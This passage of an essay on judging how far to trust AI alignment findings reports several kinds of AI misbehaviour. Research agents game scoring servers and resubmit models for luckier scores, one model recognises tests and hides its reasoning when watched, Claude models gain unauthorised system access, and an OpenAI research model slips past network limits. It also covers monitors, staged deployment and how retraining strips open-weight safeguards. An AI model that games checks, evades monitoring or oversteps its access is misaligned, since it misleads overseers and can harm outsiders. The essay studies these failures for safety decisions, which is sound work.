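Even where no single decision matters much, Christiano's argument that the target can be met depends on certain conditions. Mathematicians have proved guarantees of this kind for simpler learning problems, but not for neural networks, and Christiano relies on informal reasons to expect something similar. He also assumes that people have a perfect way to score each decision, though he knows they don't. He set up the low-stakes problem to study how to find a good way of scoring decisions, separately from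 the problem of preventing sudden catastrophes.

For alignment research, this second assumption is demanding. If human graders approve a certain kind of error, the AI will keep making it however often the developer retrains on their grades. In the example with invented numbers, an AI that lost £5 on every decision without anyone recognising it would lose the full £5 million over a million decisions, and would keep losing money at the same rate.

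Christiano warns that low-stakes decisions can still add up to disaster. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. AI systems could still do great damage there if people couldn't understand what the systems were doing. Each step would look harmless as the situation gradually got worse. A developer could reverse any of those steps if it knew which ones to reverse.

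### Publishing weights can't be undone

In August 2025, about three months after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which it can't withdraw. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could retrain the models to bypass their refusals, and that OpenAI would have no way to add safeguards or revoke access.

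Websites that host a model's weights can delete them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier to casual misuse. But anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep them or post them elsewhere. Errors are also harder to fix in open-weight models. A company that hosts a closed model can correct it for every user, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope people switch to it. If other developers have built the old version into their products, those products have the same flaws.

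*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes open-weight releases as "one-directional", since a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. The framework comes from Concordia AI, which works on AI safety and governance, and Z.AI, which publishes the weights of its own GLM models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise describes the risks as spreading internationally and irreversibly once the weights are released.

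In Christiano's terms, there is no latency k after which a correction reaches every copy of the model. A fault that does very little harm each time it occurs can keep doing damage for as long as people use the old weights, even if the developer found it within hours.

The developer therefore has to look for faults before release. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b by training versions of it, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and chemistry and in cyberattacks. Its internal safety advisers concluded that even these versions didn't reach the company's threshold for "High" capability. OpenAI also found that, on most of its biological tests, at least one existing open model came close to matching the version it had trained for misuse. This is reasonable evidence about the attacks possible in 2025, but someone who invents a better way to retrain models in 2027 will be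 able to use it on the same weights.

Findings about safeguards need particular care because so many safeguards have failed. Tse and colleagues cite research in which retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Tests of such defences can also make them look more durable than they are. People can even weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they adapt it to their own data. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data appears to last longer, because users can't reactivate an ability that the model never acquired. But they can still give the model the missing information when they use it.

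An irreversible release isn't always harmful. If a model adds little to what people can already do with other tools, a false claim about its safeguards may cause little extra harm. This is why both the framework and the safety report recommend assessing the "marginal risk" of a release. Both also warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even if each one looks acceptable. This is similar to Christiano's worry about small changes, except that nobody can reverse the earlier releases even after recognising the problem.

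Publishing a model's weights does make it easier to test, because outside researchers can study its internals and attack it with the same tools that criminals would use. Developers can get some of this benefit before taking that irreversible step. For example, Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before it published the weights.

A developer that keeps its weights private can withdraw a model only if nobody has stolen them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no known, publicly confirmed case of such a theft as of December 2025, but it noted that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A thief could remove the model's safeguards, and the stolen copy would keep working after the developer switched off its own.

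## Where do the findings produced so far fall?

To place a published finding in the grid, we need to know what decision would depend on it, which test could first expose an error, and how long that would take. We also need to know what harm could happen in the meantime and how much of it people could undo. The answers depend on how broadly someone reads the result. For example, someone could read an experiment as showing only that a training method improved a particular measure on the models tested, or more widely as showing that the method will make future models safe. Experiments mostly support narrow readings, but a developer deciding whether to release a powerful model needs to know whether a wide one is true.

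Two experiments from Anthropic, published in April and August 2026, come with enough detail to answer these questions for both readings.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on weak-to-strong training. The teacher was an open model with about half a billion weights, and the student had 4 billion. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, after learning only from the teacher's unreliable guesses. The researchers hid the correct answers from the agents. A separate server checked the student's predictions and returned a score called performance gap recovered, where 1 is perfect.

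In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two of the researchers set a human baseline by spending seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, the best of which recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their code and results on a forum. The researchers gave each agent only a vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each training example gets. Agents without these starting points soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the humans.

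The comparison favours the agents. They could invent new methods, while the humans tuned existing ones. The agents also worked for 800 hours in total, whereas two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and see each score, so the test set worked more like a practice set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. The best of many noisy scores is usually a little too high, so the 0.97 probably is too.

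The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In a mathematics task, where the student judged whether solutions were right, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. It ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. In a coding task, agents ran tests on the programs that the student was supposed to judge. Some agents trained a model many times with different random settings and kept the copy that happened to score highest.

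Agents extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and resubmitting. If the score went up, the new prediction was right. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that gamed the set-up. But none of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten for hundreds of hours of research. Researchers often test a method on data that differs somewhat from the training data, which should expose methods that rely on quirks of the training data. In the mathematics and coding tasks, however, some of these methods passed the test. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend trying the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

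Read narrowly, the finding is that a method recovered 0.97 of the gap on this task with these two models. A researcher might use it to decide which idea to try next. The code and datasets are public and each training run takes less than two hours, so someone else could probably find an error within days. Until then, a mistake would waste some computing time, and the researcher could drop the idea.

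### From the experiment to Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on tasks the agents hadn't optimised for, adjusting the settings without changing the methods. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still double the human baseline. The other method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding results worse. It relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

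Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be right, partly by comparing the label with the strong model's own view, and trains the student on the corrected labels. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They think the model's own views about the production data were too weak to correct the labels. They tried only one simple way of asking for those views and suspect a better one might have worked.

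Anthropic describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues report that it had recovered 0.78 of the gap, while another method scored 0.97. The trial therefore suggests that a good laboratory score may not carry over to a production model, but it doesn't show how the higher-scoring method would do. Testing the finding this way was also sensible, because the researchers learned that the method didn't help before any released model depended on it.

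On the wide reading, the agents have found a way for people to supervise AI systems that are more capable than the people supervising them, even on tasks that nobody can grade. The score can't confirm this, because calculating it requires correct answers, which the researchers had and hid from the agents. When nobody has the answers, the first sign of failure may be the damage from the model's mistakes.

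Anthropic says that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation and that the results don't show that AI models are general-purpose alignment scientists. But it also says that if agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked in many fields, it could use them to train agents to judge fuzzier work, such as planning a research project. A flaw in such a method could then distort the judgements that researchers would use to look for flaws.

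### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a broader set of problems, consisting of ten alignment failures that already had public benchmarks. These include deception, sycophancy, revealing private information and prompt injection, where a model obeys an instruction that someone has hidden in a document or web page.

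For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method and described it in a short paper. It had to finish the paper before seeing any results, so that it couldn't make up an explanation afterwards. Monitors, one of them also built on Opus 4.8, checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark questions or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to train an open model with 2 to 7 billion weights. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks, calculating for each one the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

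(new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

The program combined these shares using a geometric mean, which for two benchmarks is the square root of the product of the two shares. A hypothetical method that achieves 90% of the possible improvement on one benchmark and 40% on the other would score 60%. If it achieved nothing on the second benchmark, it would score zero, so an agent couldn't win by fixing one benchmark and neglecting the rest.

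The agents found improvements for all ten failures. The best methods achieved 26% of the possible improvement for sycophancy, 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking, where a model satisfies the literal measure of success instead of doing what the user wants.

Chen and colleagues compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. The humans had up to eight hours per idea and covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the checks on the model's general abilities.

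The comparison was also unequal. The humans had one attempt at each idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and treat the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine those methods. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human researchers, so this kind of search could be worthwhile even if experts would do better with more time.

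### Did the improvements carry over?

The researchers tested the methods in three further ways. On a benchmark that the agents had never seen, models trained with the top method for each failure did better than the original model. The chosen methods also improved models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, although the largest had only about 14 billion weights. Finally, the researchers used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (best) to 10. The trained models did better than the originals for almost every failure and conversation length.

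Audit scores improved much more for prompt injection than for deception. For prompt injection, the agents achieved 79% of the possible improvement on the benchmarks, and in three-turn audits the chosen method lowered the average score from 8.7 to 2.1, about 86% of the way to a perfect 1. For deception, the agents achieved 82% on the benchmarks, but the audit score fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, about 28% of the way. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did about as well in the audit, scoring 5.4. Someone who read only the deception benchmark result would therefore expect a much more honest model than the audit found. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, so they can't tell whether audit scores generally stop improving once benchmark scores pass a certain point.

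Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. When agents optimised against a single prompt injection benchmark, they achieved 71% of the possible improvement on it. They achieved 2% on a second benchmark, and on a third the model got worse (−12%).

The trained models also became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten main runs, and in five of those runs the score fell by 9.5 to 12 points. These models still passed the checks on general abilities, because the checks have so few questions that they reliably catch only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Anthropic nevertheless says in its public summary that Claude found fixes "without degrading capabilities", which is a stronger claim than the paper supports.

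A check can also prevent a false finding if researchers know what to look for. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion weights, agents worked on ten kinds of harm at once. The highest-scoring version got 48, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed every check got 21.6. Without the refusal check, the agents could have reported the score of 48, even though that model had partly learned to refuse requests.

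The researchers also checked all 1,601 of the agents' attempts for cheating and confirmed it in 39. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents copied a benchmark's format or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the methods the paper reports came from these 39 attempts. The true number of cheating attempts could be higher, since monitors can count only the cheating they detect. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces a benchmark called HackBench and reports that current research agents aren't good enough at locating hacks, so using more agents as reviewers may not shorten the detection delay much.

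### "Reliably" or "well-characterized"?

This study first appeared in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and Anthropic (2026) published a summary under the same title on 28 August. A later version of the paper drops "Reliably" from the title and adds "Well-characterized".

"Reliably" is fair in that the agents found an improvement for every failure they worked on. But a reader could take it to mean that developers can depend on the fixes, or that agents can fix alignment failures in general. "Well-characterized" limits the claim to failures that researchers already know about and can measure.

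The later version is more careful elsewhere too. The earlier abstract said the methods improved safety "while preserving general capability", and the later one says "largely preserving". It also specifies that the humans' methods were "one-shot". In the August paper, the researchers wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. They now refer to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", which is more accurate because people choose the benchmarks and AI judges grade some of the answers.

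In both versions, Chen and colleagues' main conclusion is that automating alignment research on well-characterized failures may be practical in the near term. They warn that the results may not apply to hard-to-supervise research and that benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use. They also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

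### Has a released model used any of these findings?

Neither study reports a released model that uses one of its methods. In the closest case, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The early version had received some alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic gives its products. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on it. The best set contained about 2,400 examples and brought the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

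That is impressive for so little data, and it is closer to the situation people worry about, where a model helps align its successor. But Sonnet 5 was optimising against the Petri audit, so Petri was no longer the independent test it had been in the main experiments. The released Opus 4.8 got its score from Anthropic's own production training.

Findings from AI agents may still have influenced released models, since a company may adopt a small improvement without publishing where it came from.

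### Placing the findings

The narrow findings from both studies belong in the top-left cell of the grid, where errors show quickly and their consequences are easy to undo. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and a type of jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards) on targeted tests. That result probably belongs in the same cell.

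If a developer used the fixes in a product, they would no longer all fall in the same cell. The sycophancy fix would stay where it is, like the flattery fix in the original grid. People might also notice a failed privacy fix within days, but nobody can make leaked medical records private again. A failed deception fix could go unnoticed for much longer, because people who believe a false answer have no reason to report it.

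On the wide reading, the ten fixes would be a reason to think a more capable successor is safe. This claim belongs in the bottom right-hand cell. A model could do well on all ten failures and still have an eleventh that nobody has measured. New or rare failures often have no benchmark, as Chen and colleagues note, so the first clear evidence of one might be real harm.

Recent incidents at Anthropic make this easier to imagine. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) discusses cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It attributes them to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems in earlier system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, but knowing about them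 wasn't enough to prevent the incidents.

The delays in the table are rough judgements, and the rows about products describe possible uses that neither study reports.

| Finding | Decision that would rest on it | First test that could expose an error, and likely delay | Harm in the meantime | What people could undo | Place in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak-to-strong, narrow:** a method recovers 0.97 of the gap on one task | Which idea to try next | A run on a new dataset; days | Wasted computing time | Almost everything, by dropping the idea | Quick to expose, easy to undo |
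| **Weak-to-strong in production:** a method improves a model like Sonnet 4 | Whether to add the method to production training | A trial before release; days or weeks | Little, if the trial comes first | Almost everything before release, less once other models learn from this one | Quick to expose, easy to undo before release |
| **Weak-to-strong, wide:** people can supervise AI more capable than themselves | Whether to train a model on tasks nobody can grade | No direct test, since nobody has the correct answers; possibly years | The model learns its graders' mistakes and people rely on its work | Perhaps little, if it has helped train its successors | Slow to expose, hard to undo |
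| **Ten failures, narrow:** a method reduces deception in a small model on benchmarks | Which method to study further | A new benchmark or an audit; days | Wasted computing time | Almost everything, by dropping the method | Quick to expose, easy to undo |
| **A3, narrow:** an agent reduces sycophancy, political bias and a type of jailbreak on targeted tests | Whether to develop the agent further | New tests of the same failures; days | Wasted computing time | Almost everything, by dropping the approach | Quick to expose, easy to undo |
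| **Sycophancy fix in a chatbot** | Whether to release the updated model | Users' complaints; days or weeks | Flattery and bad advice | The update, but not what people did on its advice | Quick to expose, mostly easy to undo |
| **Privacy fix in an AI agent** | Whether to let the agent handle personal records | A test with invented records, or a real leak; days to months | Strangers see private information | The agent's access, but not the leak | Often quick to expose, hard to undo |
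| **Ten failures, wide:** the methods make a more capable successor safe | Whether to release the successor | Use in situations where it could do serious harm; unknown | Possibly catastrophic | Possibly nothing | Slow or dangerous to expose, hard to undo |

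## When should a developer act on a finding, test it first, or refuse to rely on it?

A developer that knows which decision depends on a finding can act on the finding, test it first or refuse to rely on it. The best choice depends on how likely the finding is to be false and how much there is to gain or lose. Let B be the gain from acting if the finding is true, L the loss from acting if it is false, and q the chance that it is false. (In the earlier formula for exposing flaws, q was the chance of recognising a flaw when it appears.) On average, acting yields:

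(1 − q)B − qL

Refusing yields zero, because the developer carries on as before. Acting is therefore better than refusing only if q is below:

B ÷ (B + L)

Suppose B is 10. If L is 1, the developer should act if the chance of error is below about 91%. The limit falls to about 17% if L is 50, just under 5% if L is 200, and 0.1% if L is 10,000. The same evidence can therefore justify using a finding to choose the next experiment but not to release a model.

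The developer can use the formula without a precise estimate of q, because they only need to know whether q is above or below the limit. If the limit is 91%, almost any competent experiment is good enough. If the limit is 0.1%, the developer needs to know that fewer than one in a thousand such findings are wrong, and nobody has a track record like that for research by AI agents.

L has to include harm to people outside the company. Suppose L is 50 but the developer would bear only 10 of it. If it ignored everyone else's losses, it would accept a 50% chance of error instead of 17%. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi discusses this problem for damage that AI companies cause during training. He would accept some damage if it were well within the company's ability to pay and the company did pay, but he considers damage with no upper limit very different.

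### How much evidence is enough?

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued that the evidence we require should depend on how serious a mistake would be. We'd want to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but we'd accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves this.

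Rudner argued against the view that scientists can do their work without making value judgements. No hypothesis is ever completely verified, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. He argued that this decision depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong.

One objection is that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted a hypothesis, that this probability is correct. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that his argument is flawed, but she defends a version of his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

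When an automated research agent reports that "this monitor works", it has decided how much evidence is enough, perhaps without knowing whether the developer will use the monitor on a student project or on a dangerous model. A more useful report would state what the agent tested, how often the monitor failed and how likely the conclusion is to be wrong. The developer could then decide how much risk of error to accept for each use. Rudner's reply still partly applies, because the developer has to decide whether to believe the agent's estimate of its own chance of error.

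### Comparing the choices

Suppose a finding has a 10% chance of being false, and that acting on it would gain 10 if it is true and lose 50 if it is false. This is below the break-even chance of error, about 17%, so acting is better than refusing, though testing first may be better still.

Suppose acting on a true finding brings a benefit of 10, but testing it first delays the benefit and reduces it to 9. A perfect test accepts every true finding and rejects every false one, so the developer gains 9 if the finding is true and loses nothing if it is false.

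| Choice | Loss if false | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 50 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 |
| Run a perfect test, then act if the finding passes | 50 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |
| Wait without learning anything, then act | 50 | 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 50 = 3.1 |
| Act and watch, if an error would show quickly and be easy to undo | 3 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 3 = 8.7 |
| Act at once | 200 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11 |
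| Run a test that catches half of errors, then act if the finding passes | 200 | 0.9 × 9 − 0.05 × 200 = −1.9 |
| Refuse | Any | 0 |

In the "act and watch" row, an error would do 0.5 of damage a day for the four days before ordinary use exposed it, and undoing it would add 1, for a total loss of 3. Acting and watching for errors is better here than even a perfect test, because testing would delay a benefit that is probably real to prevent a small loss.

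Watching's advantage over testing depends on how quickly an error shows. At 0.5 a day, the damage reaches 8 after 16 days, and undoing the error adds 1, for a total loss of 9. At that point, watching and testing both yield 8.1. If the error would take longer than 16 days to show, the developer should test first.

When L is 200, a test that catches half of errors isn't good enough. If the finding passes, its chance of being false falls from 10% to about 5.3%, but the limit is now 4.3% (9 ÷ 209). The developer should refuse to rely on the finding, even though it is probably true. It would be worth using if it passed a test that catches more than about 60% of errors. If L were 2,000, the test would have to catch about 96%.

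A developer's internal tests can also harm people outside the company, as the July 2026 incident involving the AI company Hugging Face showed. Britain's AI Security Institute also accidentally launched an attack while testing a frontier model, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*. Suppose the perfect test in the example had a 5% chance of causing harm of 100. Its average harm would be 5, so testing first would yield 3.1, less than the 4 from acting at once. The developer would need a safer test and could refuse to rely on the finding until it had one.

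### When is waiting worthwhile?

If the developer waits but learns nothing, the result falls from 4 to 3.1. If it waits and runs a perfect test, the result rises to 8.1. The difference between 3.1 and 8.1 is the average loss that the test prevents (10% of 50, or 5).

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a similar choice about land. Someone who leaves a forest alone can still build there later, but can't bring the forest back after building. If people expect to learn more about what the forest is worth, keeping it has an extra value that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. This is true even for people who don't mind risk. In the same year, Claude Henry showed that people who plan as though the average outcome were certain make irreversible choices too readily.

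A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights is in much the same position, because it can't take them back. If outside researchers are likely to find out in the next few months whether the safeguards survive retraining, keeping the weights private until then lets the developer use the results in its decision.

People don't always have reason to postpone a decision they can't undo. Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that expecting better information can justify either more or less caution now, depending on how costs and benefits change with the size of the decision. Alistair Ulph and David Ulph applied this to climate change in 1997. Carbon emissions are hard to reverse, but if people expect to learn soon how harmful they are, it may be reasonable to emit more in the meantime than if they expected to learn nothing, because they can make deeper cuts later if the emissions prove very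 harmful.

Similarly, a developer that will soon have a better monitor might reasonably allow a slightly larger trial today. This works only if people can adjust the trial's size and later caution can make up for earlier mistakes. Publishing weights is all or nothing, so Arrow and Fisher's argument applies to it more directly. Delay can also cause irreversible losses, for instance if a competitor releases something less safe in the meantime.

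Arrow and Fisher's landowner learns while leaving the forest alone, but a developer may learn nothing about a finding until someone tests or uses it. So a developer that proposes to wait should be able to name the result it is waiting for and say how that result would change its decision.

OpenAI had an answer of this kind in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards: the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its Astra model might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while OpenAI ran smaller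 ones to gather evidence about the models' behaviour and check its safeguards.

It is less clear how much OpenAI learned about the model's alignment. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, says safety testers found that Astra could recognise a test about half the time and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. She says the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. Her account is brief and secondhand, and OpenAI may have had other evidence. But if a model would pass a test whether or not it was safe, waiting for the result is like the row in the table where the developer learns nothing.

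OpenAI also used the pause to isolate untrusted code, restrict network access and expand monitoring, all of which could limit the damage if its judgement about a model was wrong. In the example, suppose the developer learns nothing about the finding while it waits but uses the time to reduce L from 50 to 20. The average result is then 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 20, or 6.1, which is better than acting at once.

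### "Only in research"

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises Britain's National Health Service on which treatments to fund. When a treatment is promising but the evidence is uncertain, NICE has two options besides approving or rejecting it. It can recommend the treatment "only in research", so that patients receive it only as part of a study, or approve it "with research", so that it is available for general use while further research continues.

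In 2012 Karl Claxton and colleagues set out a framework for choosing between these options. They ask whether a treatment's expected benefits justify its costs and whether more evidence would be valuable. They also ask whether researchers could still gather that evidence after approval, whether some of the uncertainty will resolve by itself, and whether approval would irreversibly commit money or other resources.

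Under this framework, a treatment can look worthwhile on the current evidence and still belong "only in research". General approval might make a good trial impossible, because few patients would join one and risk getting the old treatment if their doctor could give them the new one. A hospital might also have to buy expensive equipment that would be useless if the treatment failed. Such a treatment matches the case in the worked example where acting yields 4, refusing yields 0, and testing first yields 8.1.

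In alignment, the rule would let a developer release a fix for flattery "with research". The developer could give most users the new version and keep some on the old one for comparison. It would have to measure flattery directly, since the users who tried the GPT-4o update before its release seemed to like it.

A monitor that seems to catch 99% of sabotage is a better candidate for "only in research". The developer could run it alongside human code reviewers and see what each misses. Replacing the reviewers immediately would remove the comparison that could show the monitor was failing. Similarly, the developer could keep using the weak-to-strong recipe on tasks with known answers before using it to train a model on tasks nobody can grade.

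This comparison with medicine has limits. NICE doesn't make the treatments it assesses, while AI developers usually judge their own findings. Medical researchers can also confine most of a trial's risk to a small number of consenting patients, but an "only in research" recommendation would offer little protection against a model that might escape from the laboratory.

### Widening use in steps

Staged deployment means expanding a system's use in steps, with each step depending on the results of the previous one. This lets a developer learn from real use while limiting the harm an error can do.

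OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages. In the research stage, models work inside sandboxes (restricted computing environments), with no live internet access during frontier training. Employees then use the models for practical work, and finally people outside the company get access. A model has to pass a safety review before each move. OpenAI relies most on isolation and monitoring during training, when it knows least about a model's alignment. As the model gets wider access, safety depends more on the model behaving well, so a false finding about alignment becomes more dangerous at each stage.

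Limited use can reveal faults that tests have missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. After the company's usual evaluations, a limited group inside OpenAI used the model, and it failed in new ways. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and improved the model's training and monitoring before restoring limited access. OpenAI also found that models that did better on the new tests later behaved more safely in real use. This is OpenAI's own account, but it is a good example of limited use changing what happened at the next stage.

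A small first stage doesn't always reduce total harm. If a flaw appears at random in a small share of uses, people may notice it only after about the same number of uses, however quickly those uses happen. A release to 5% of users could then do roughly as much damage as a full release before anyone notices the flaw, only more slowly.

A small release helps more when detection or repair takes a fixed amount of time. If investigators need three days to confirm a complaint, a service with 10,000 uses a day would have another 30,000 uses in that time, while a trial with 5% of that traffic would have 1,500. A small release also helps more if the first users are unusually good at recognising faults, as a developer's own engineers may be. And some damage grows much faster than the number of users, for example if a model's false answers get into the training data for its successors.

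Staging suits the low-stakes decisions Christiano describes, where no single mistake does much damage. It gives little protection against a model that behaves well until it has enough access to do something catastrophic. Each successful stage would make such a model look safer, so the developer would give it more access.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

Before using a system, a developer should write down what would lead it to withdraw the system. Later, customers may depend on the system, and employees who have worked on it for months may explain away a bad result.

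Suppose a developer accepts the finding that a monitor catches 99% of sabotage. The developer could plant 200 acts of sabotage each month and commit to bringing back full human review if the monitor misses more than five, so everyone would know in advance what counts as failure. A monitor that really catches 99% would fail this check less than 2% of the time, while one that catches only 95% would fail about 94% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and the check covers only the kinds of sabotage that the developer thinks to plant.

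AI companies already have similar policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that developers' policies included conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards weren't good enough. These conditions mostly concern a model's capabilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) prioritizes risks that are, among other things, "measurable" and "instantaneous or irremediable". These criteria resemble testability and reversibility, although OpenAI applies them to dangerous capabilities rather than research findings.

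The framework treats measurability differently from the grid. At the time, OpenAI listed intentional underperformance and undermining safeguards only as subjects for research, because they didn't yet meet all its criteria. This is understandable, since it is hard to set a threshold for something nobody can measure. But a developer using a finding to decide whether to trust a model should be more cautious when the risk is hard to measure.

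In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring more evidence before training as well as before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls this standard an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make the argument as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

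Under the guidelines, several senior managers would review the argument, and each could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist among them. These vetoes should lower the chance of approving a bad run, but not by much if all the reviewers miss the same problem. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so the power to stop a run isn't concentrated at one level of management.

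The guidelines also cover what happens after approval. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, the affected run should stop automatically. OpenAI also wants developers to be able to trace where they used a misaligned model's output, such as in training data or grades, so they can remove its effects. Such tracing would have been useful in the goblin case, and it would help whenever later research has relied on a false finding.

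An incident that month shows why an automatic stop matters. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours after that. In August, OpenAI had said that its teams should pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes of an alert. If that rule applied here, the run stopped about two hours late.

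According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command. This greatly shortens one part of the delay, but a person or an automated system still has to give the command. Monitoring also raises computing costs. In August, Help Net Security put the extra computing at an estimated 20% of what the monitored models use, and a developer should include this when comparing monitoring with testing.

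The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment. The stages OpenAI described in November fill some of that gap. thezvi thinks the guidelines would be a big improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but he doubts they would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wants developers to treat a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. A blocked attempt is evidence that a finding about the model's alignment may be false, and it does less harm than a successful one, so developers have little reason to wait for a success before responding.

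OpenAI has since suggested that companies share some of these conditions. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set level of capability. They would define the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses some improvements, including those from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures. If a model becomes more dangerous without crossing an agreed level, its developer won't have to show that its safeguards are still adequate.

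### The model OpenAI didn't release

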